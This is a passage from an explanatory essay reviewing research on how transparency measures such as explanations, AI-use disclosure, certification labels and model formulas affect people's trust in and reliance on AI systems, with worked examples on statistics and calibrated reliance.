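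People who tell a pollster they would trust an audited system are predicting their own reactions, and they lose nothing if they are wrong. They are probably imagining an audit that the system passes. A real audit may have mixed results, as the Michigan team's study of the sepsis model did, or they may never hear of it. They may also doubt the auditor once they learn who paid for the work, which a poll question about "independent experts" leaves out.

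People can also support goals in a survey that may conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, and 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank safety against staying ahead of China. Someone choosing a medical chatbot faces a similar choice if the audited one costs more or works less well.

Experiments are better evidence because researchers can give information to some people and withhold it from others at random. With enough people, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in trust is probably due to the information. Researchers often report its size as Cohen's d:

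d = (average trust in one group − average trust in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The experiments below test four things that people call transparency. A rejected loan applicant might receive any of them.

| Treatment | What the applicant might receive |
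|---|---|
| Access to the algorithm | A link to the bank's scoring program |
| Explanation | A letter saying that the bank refused the loan because of two missed payments |
| Disclosure of AI use | A note saying that the loan officer used AI |
| Certification label | A seal showing that an outside body has approved the system |

### Access to an algorithm, or an explanation of it

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested access and explanation separately in two invented cases. In one, the government used an algorithm to refuse a visa, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. In the other, an algorithm led to a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion. The experiment drew on the theory that people more readily accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they think the procedure was fair.

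Explaining the algorithm raised trust more than making it accessible did. Part of the effect extended to the official who made the decision, so an agency that explains its software may also gain trust for its staff. But the results differed between the visa and welfare cases, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that the effects did not hold reliably across different kinds of decision.

The stronger effect of explanations makes sense if most people cannot read code. Access to the code might still help a visa applicant indirectly, if a newspaper or a charity examined the program and told her what it had found. An experiment that gives people access and immediately asks how much they trust the decision cannot measure this indirect effect.

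*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access affected trust too. Transparency had a larger effect on decisions that gave officials more discretion. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as "mixed". Researchers in two very different countries have now found that explanations raise trust, but their results on access differ. Chinese citizens may value access more than the people in the original study did, or one of the results may be due to chance.

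Police forces also use algorithms to make recommendations to the public. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such recommendations. The second, with 1,005 people, tested explanations of exactly what citizens had to do to get the result they wanted. Every kind of explanation raised trust, and the explanations affected people's behaviour as well as their answers to questions about trust. Grimmelikhuijsen was one of the researchers, so this work is less independent of the original study than the Chinese replication.

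Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, a police force could gain trust with an explanation that doesn't help anyone judge the recommendation. A bank could do the same with a polite letter that gives a true but unimportant reason for refusing a loan.

### Plain explanations in France, Germany and Italy

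Explaining how a system works in general is different from explaining one decision. European law requires some companies to give general explanations, and *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) tested whether these make people more willing to accept AI. The study surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person judged six systems, one each from finance, health, public services, employment, online shopping and digital media.

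Every participant read a neutral description of each system, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation. This is a stricter test than giving the other group nothing to read, because then any difference might have come from learning what the system was for.

The explanations made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide for them. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi attributed most of this increase to better attitudes towards the systems, and a smaller part to changes in what people believed about them. A bank's customers might therefore feel more comfortable with its loan model after reading an explanation without changing their view of how accurate it is. This breakdown is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not assign people's attitudes.

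Explanations did not remove people's worries, especially about privacy. Someone who objects to a bank reading her phone records will still object after the bank clearly explains why it reads them. Similarly, Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients opposed Smart Check even though the city had consulted its members about how it worked.

### Admitting that AI was used

Transparency can also mean telling people that AI was used in some work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments measured trust in the person or company using AI, not directly in AI itself.

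More than 5,000 people took part, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed the use of AI.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed it.

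A 16% drop would take a trust rating of 5 down to 4.2. Gentler wording did not prevent the drop, even when the message said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked more closely at the reasons. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw a loading symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46). With an effect of this size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one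 who saw no disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time.

The experiment had only 94 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. A second experiment with the same design found the same pattern. Dismissing someone is an unusually personal task, though, and people might object less to a director who used ChatGPT to write a delivery schedule.

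Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because it draws attention to someone working in a way others don't expect. Readers first see the director's behaviour as unusual, then doubt his commitment to the job and his sincerity, and so trust him less. If this is right, the loss should shrink as using AI at work becomes normal. However, they said in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that it was unclear whether the loss would fade.

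People's reaction to openness is hard to separate from their reaction to learning that someone used AI. Readers of the letter without a disclosure probably assumed that the director had written it himself. Schilke told Ober that people can gain less trust by being transparent than they lose by revealing something unflattering. But in the 2025 experiments, trust also fell whether or not people already knew that AI was involved, which suggests that learning about the AI use does not fully explain the loss.

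Other experiments have also found that people think less of work done with AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a written message and varied whether AI had written it, helped to write it or played no part. They found a clear "AI penalty" both when AI had written the message and when it had only helped.

### When someone else reveals it

Trust fell even further in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when someone else exposed the use of AI. A company that hides its use of AI is therefore taking a gamble. Suppose that disclosure costs a company 18% of its customers' trust and exposure costs 30%. (The second number is invented.) If q is the chance of exposure, hiding costs the company less trust on average when

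q × 30% < 18%

or when q is below 60%. A company that cares only about trust, and thinks an outsider is unlikely to find out, will keep quiet. One that expects its use of AI to come out would do better to mention it at the start.

This is a problem for disclosure laws that officials barely enforce, such as New York City's hiring law. The few employers that post the required notices may lose applicants' trust while their competitors lose nothing. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that governments should enforce mandatory disclosure firmly, so that honest companies are not the only ones to lose trust. Outside inspectors can help by raising q.

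### How much detail to give

The amount of detail may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles that had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The articles covered politics and lifestyle and varied in how much AI had contributed. Detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust scores and made them less likely to subscribe, while one-line disclosures made little difference to either.

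The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line version. Still, around two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures, even though those were the ones that lowered their trust. This suggests that a newspaper would learn little about how readers will react to disclosures by asking which ones they want.

Readers also checked the articles' sources more often when they saw a disclosure, and most often when it was detailed. Readers who check a doubtful article are better protected than those who believe it, though a newspaper might be unhappy about losing their trust. That loss is a failure of transparency only if the article deserved more trust than readers gave it.

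### Certification labels

Most people cannot judge a technical audit for themselves. A job seeker may not know what the ratios in a New York bias audit mean. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing information cannot solve this problem for the most capable systems, because much of it is confidential and takes expertise to understand. A certification label gives people an expert's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

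Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested such labels in three studies. A simple label increased people's intention to use an AI system, and it raised both their cognitive trust (the belief that the system is competent and reliable) and their affective trust (more a feeling of security). The change in cognitive trust helped explain why people became more willing to use the system. Labels that listed the principles of trustworthy AI worked better than labels that did not.

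Seeing labelled systems also made people trust unlabelled ones less. This gives companies a reason to seek certification, since their product may look worse once a rival has a label. But a university that releases a good model and cannot afford to have it certified would lose as much trust as a company whose model had failed the test. The public would need to know how many developers had applied before they could conclude much from a missing label.

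Like opinion polls, these studies measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Random assignment still makes them better evidence than polls of a difference between the groups. The studies also don't show how a label would affect trust over several years. If a certified system caused a scandal, people might stop trusting the label and every other system that carried it.

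### Why surveys find a stronger link than experiments

Researchers have studied the link between transparency and trust more than almost any other question about how people use AI. In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. They recorded 121 claims from 116 papers about the effect of transparency on trust, more than for any other cause and effect in the collection. The results varied greatly with the type of study.

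| Type of study | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Transparency raised trust in 91% of the claims from uncontrolled studies but only 57% of those from experiments. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do not explain the gap, but a common weakness of surveys could produce it. A typical survey asks the same people how transparent a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system for another reason may give it high marks for both.

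Suppose a bank surveys 1,000 customers, half of whom have always had good service. Of these, 80% call its loan model transparent and 80% trust it. Among the other half, 20% call it transparent and 20% trust it. Suppose also that within each half, people who call the model transparent are no more likely to trust it than people who don't. The bank would get these results:

| | Customers | Customers who trust the model |
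|---|---|---|
| Call the model transparent | 500 | 340 (68%) |
| Do not call it transparent | 500 | 160 (32%) |

Here, good service produced both answers and transparency had no effect on trust, but the bank might conclude that transparency more than doubles it. People who already trust a system may also see it as transparent because they assume its makers have nothing to hide. The same caution applies to Gallup's finding that 46% of people who use AI trust it to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Using AI may build trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

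### Why 8 out of 14 is not an effect size

The counts in the *Atlas* do not measure how much transparency raises trust. Researchers would estimate that with a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes and gives more weight to more precise studies. Counting gives a tiny increase the same weight as a huge one, and an experiment with 40 people the same weight as one with 1,000. One paper can also contribute several claims. Experts have not yet checked how accurately the language model extracted the claims, and the collection includes only papers that are free to read.

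Counting results can also make a real effect look unreliable. Suppose transparency always raises trust by a d of 0.3, and 14 teams each test it with two groups of 100 people. An experiment of that size has about a 56% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. On average, about eight teams would report that transparency raises trust and six would report no effect, which is the split in the *Atlas*. The six would miss the effect because their experiments were too small to detect it reliably.

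If transparency had no effect, we would expect fewer than one significant increase in 14 experiments by chance. Finding eight increases and no decreases is some evidence that transparency often raises trust. This evidence is weaker if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no significant effect. Transparency could also have a large effect in some settings and none in others, which would produce the same split, and there is a hint of this in the visa and welfare cases.

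Studies also use the label "transparency" for very different treatments. One study in the *Atlas*, by Ngo, found that people's intention to use fake-news detection and social recommendation systems rose with transparency up to a point and then fell. In another, Ha and colleagues gave people AI suggestions for exploring data, with four levels of transparency. The level did not significantly affect how much people said they trusted the system, but they used more of its suggestions on the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate.

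## Does transparency help people trust the right systems?

More trust in a system is good only if the system is reliable. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, so a clear explanation that made nurses trust it more would have left patients worse off. Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's reliability. Researchers usually test for it by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and recording which advice they follow. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from an AI system, and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Anything that makes people follow all advice more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

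### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to trust and too little to whether people and institutions deserve it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she cites a British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone who trusts doctors in general may still have good reason to distrust one of them. Other people's trust is also poor evidence that something deserves trust. O'Neill mocks advertisements that claim 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. By the same reasoning, people can't use the Gallup polls on AI to decide which chatbot to believe.

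Other people decide whether to trust an organisation, so it can only behave well and offer evidence that it does. O'Neill says that people judging a particular claim or promise need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. They can get this from experience with a newsagent, but with a large institution whose work they don't understand, they need indirect evidence, such as an audit. O'Neill thinks an audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy.

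Evidence also has to be in a form that its audience can assess. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which may protect a hospital from lawsuits but is often incomprehensible to the patient who signs it. She thinks doctors might earn more trust with a short, honest account of the treatment. A bank that responded to complaints from Riverside by publishing its model's weights would repeat the hospital's mistake. But simplified evidence can mislead. A school league table that counts exam passes is easy to read, but misleading if a pass doesn't mean the same in every subject.

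O'Neill also observes that public trust declined during the decades when governments demanded more accountability. This doesn't show that accountability caused the decline, and she accepts that real misconduct explains some of it. People may also have learned of failures that would once have stayed hidden, in which case their lower trust was better placed.

### Can public scrutiny make experts worse?

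O'Neill warned in 2002 that people who must publish their reasons may invent respectable ones. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that honest experts may do something worse and act only on reasons the public can follow. Much of an expert's skill lies in judgements that are hard to put into words, and an expert who must justify every decision to outsiders may stop relying on those judgements.

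Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities. For years its ratings depended heavily on how much of each donation reached the people the charity served. Donors, including Nguyen, found this sensible, but it pushed charities to cut running costs until some could not hire the specialists they needed. New York City's hiring law could have a similar effect if software makers adjust their tools to reach a ratio of 0.8, whether or not the tools choose good employees.

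Nguyen accepts that transparency helps to fight corruption and bias, which also thrive when people don't have to explain their judgements, and does not want to abolish it. Experts at New York's DNA laboratory used their discretion to add a function that discarded evidence. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* cites Intemann's reply that objections like Nguyen's are reasons to qualify the demand for transparency but not to abandon it.

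The same article distinguishes disclosing information from exposing people to public criticism and sanctions, which helps to explain what went wrong with the charities. Publishing their accounts would probably have done little harm if donors had not used one crude figure from them to decide where to send money. Nguyen's argument is about explaining expert work to the public. An engineer who answers to another engineer has less need to simplify her reasons, so inspection by specialists avoids much of the problem, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the specialists.

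### Relying on an inspector

Nobody, including an inspector, can check everything for themselves. In *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (2018), Nguyen discusses Elijah Millgram's argument that knowledge has become too specialised for any one person to assess a practical argument that draws on several fields. An audit of a hospital's AI system might require medicine, statistics and software engineering, and each specialist on the team would have to rely on the others. In her 2002 lectures, published online by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill said there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians.

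But people who can't assess an inspector's analysis can still learn useful things about the inspector. A Riverside borrower could ask who chose and paid the auditor, whether the bank could have blocked an unfavourable report, and whether anyone had rechecked the auditor's earlier work. The answers would give her some of the evidence O'Neill says she needs.

Pollution audits in Gujarat show how badly reliance on auditors can go wrong. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, so at least 52 of every 93 plants that passed exceeded it. Residents who believed a nearby plant's clean audit would have been wrong more often than right. They would have needed independent measurements from a sample of plants to discover this, but they could have understood the result without knowing how to measure smoke.

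Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to test and certify how well AI systems perform, instead of giving users explanations that may not match what a complex model does. This suits users who only need to know whether a system works. However, a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. The bank's loan model, for example, could have earned one by doing well against the bank's own faulty records. A certificate therefore needs to state plainly what the inspector tested and what evidence they used.

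### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and the researchers made sure that every version gave the same price for nearly all the flats.

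People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, their guesses were off by an average of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. People who saw the eight-fact formula guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Understanding the simple model did not lead people to follow it more closely when it was right.

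The researchers included some strange flats that the model overvalued. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The flat was invented, so it had no true price, but the researchers were confident that the model's price was far too high. Seeing the model's formula made people less likely to correct this error. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the formula valued the flat at $1.43 million on average, while people who didn't valued it at $1.32 million.

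Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the flat. When a message warned that the flat was unusual, both groups lowered their average estimate to $1.27 million, and the formula no longer did harm. The formula also did no harm in the third experiment, where participants priced every flat themselves before seeing the model. The problem therefore depends on how and when people see a model's workings. All the participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

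### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

People often have to choose an AI system before they know how good it is. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a small market to study this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

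Some participants saw each system's test accuracy. This was useful but incomplete, because a third of the bad systems had high test scores and failed only in use. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected participants working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The table shows how often a delegated answer should be right under these assumptions.

| Good systems among the ten | Picking at random | Picking one with a high test score |
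|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 81% |
| 4 | 45% | 65% |
| 1 | 23% | 34% |

When four of the systems are good, delegating is a good idea only if participants have the test scores. If only one is good, participants should ignore the AI systems even with the scores, because a high-scoring system is still usually bad.

Participants used the scores sensibly when choosing a system. A right answer earned 30 coins, and seeing the scores raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions when seven systems were good and by 24 when four were. When only one was good, the gain was 8 coins and could have been due to chance. But the scores did not change how often people delegated. Participants still delegated too little when good systems were common and too much when good systems were rare.

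### What reluctance to delegate costs

Thirty of the 330 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, and saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. Anyone who expected to be right less than 90% of the time should have delegated every decision to the good system. On average, these thirty participants delegated 57.7% of their decisions.

Delegating to the good system earns 0.9 × 30 = 27 coins on average, while answering alone earns 0.55 × 30 = 16.5. Each decision a participant keeps therefore costs 10.5 coins. Participants kept 42.3% of their 30 decisions, or about 12.7, so the expected cost is:

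12.7 × 10.5 ≈ 133 coins

That loss is 16% of the 810 coins they could expect from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues report a slightly higher average loss of 147 coins, with participants giving about 22 right answers instead of 27. This would fit if participants were right only 51% of the time when they answered alone. Over 1,000 decisions, people who were right 55% of the time alone and equally reluctant to delegate would make about 148 unnecessary mistakes.

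Still, participants with complete information earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than those who had the same ten systems and no information. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people kept decisions because they were overconfident, wanted control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations. The 147 coins were worth only about 49 pence, and some participants may have been happy to give that up to judge hotel reviews themselves. People might behave differently when more is at stake, such as when a patient chooses between diagnoses.

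### Warning people about a model's limits

Companies could also tell users where a system is likely to fail. In a preregistered study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma risk score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants first received one of five introductions. The most candid one showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

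The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance. People who received the candid introduction differed from those who had seen no examples in three of six comparisons of trust in individual predictions and four of six comparisons of estimated accuracy. The candid introduction made no clear difference to their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for earlier attitudes. Whether the examples in the other introductions showed the system at its most or least confident did not matter either.

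Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's real performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. This comparison overstates the effect of the cases, because the system's accuracy differed between sets. Someone who rated every prediction at 70% would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another, even if they ignored the cases entirely. The two effects were much closer in the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

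Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

### Why experience needs feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how learning the right answers affects which chatbots persuade people. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Helpful chatbots always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for a wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbots persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%.

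The questions were deliberately hard, so people might do better on subjects they know. But people often ask a chatbot for help because they don't know the subject. Many also use AI where feedback arrives late or never. A loan officer who rejects an applicant on a model's advice will not find out whether she would have repaid. The officer can't learn from experience how much to trust those rejections unless the bank sometimes lends to people the model would reject.

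### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow advice whether or not it was right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse when its answer was wrong. An explanation gives the user reasons to agree, and a language model can write fluent reasons for a false answer.

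In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately, and some saw a written explanation. As participants received more of this information, they followed both right and wrong advice more often and got no better at telling the two apart.

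People were especially willing to follow the advice when they saw that the photographs and specifications agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be right. In many real systems, disagreement between sources does signal a less reliable answer, so relying on agreement may be a sensible habit that did not help in this experiment. In those systems, the participants' failure to react to disagreement would be the more serious problem.

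Explanations still made participants' decisions more accurate overall, which can happen even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose that 75 of 100 pieces of advice are right, and that an explanation makes people 8 percentage points more likely to follow any of them. They will follow six more right pieces and two more wrong ones, so their accuracy improves. If only 40 pieces are right later, the same explanation will do more harm than good. A company that measures only overall accuracy would not anticipate this.

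Explanations do not always have this effect. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the factors behind a prediction led them to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that may explain the difference. Explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than accepting it. In one study, links to sources worked better than explanations, helping people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An explanation may give readers nothing to check, whereas they can open a source and see whether it supports the answer.

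### Information for users and for specialists

Lay users benefit most from information directly relevant to the choice they are making. Test scores helped people avoid bad AI systems, a warning about an unusual flat helped them correct its price, and feedback helped them recognise a chatbot that was always wrong. People can use such information without understanding how the system works, but someone has to check the scores and decide which cases deserve a warning. A company that wants to sell its system has reasons to favour it in both tasks.

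Formulas, weights and training records are mainly useful to specialists. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent flats that their model would misprice because they had seen in its formula how much a bathroom added to the price. Seeing the same formula made ordinary participants worse at noticing the mistake. Publishing it could still help those participants if a specialist read it and warned them about flats with too many bathrooms.

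Detail can also help beginners if it is about the case and not the model. Mishra and colleagues mention research on medical images in which more detailed AI output helped the least experienced people most. Likewise, a rejected borrower may have no use for the bank's code but know more about her own finances than any auditor does. If the bank's letter says it refused her because of two missed payments, she can check her statements and discover that she never missed one.
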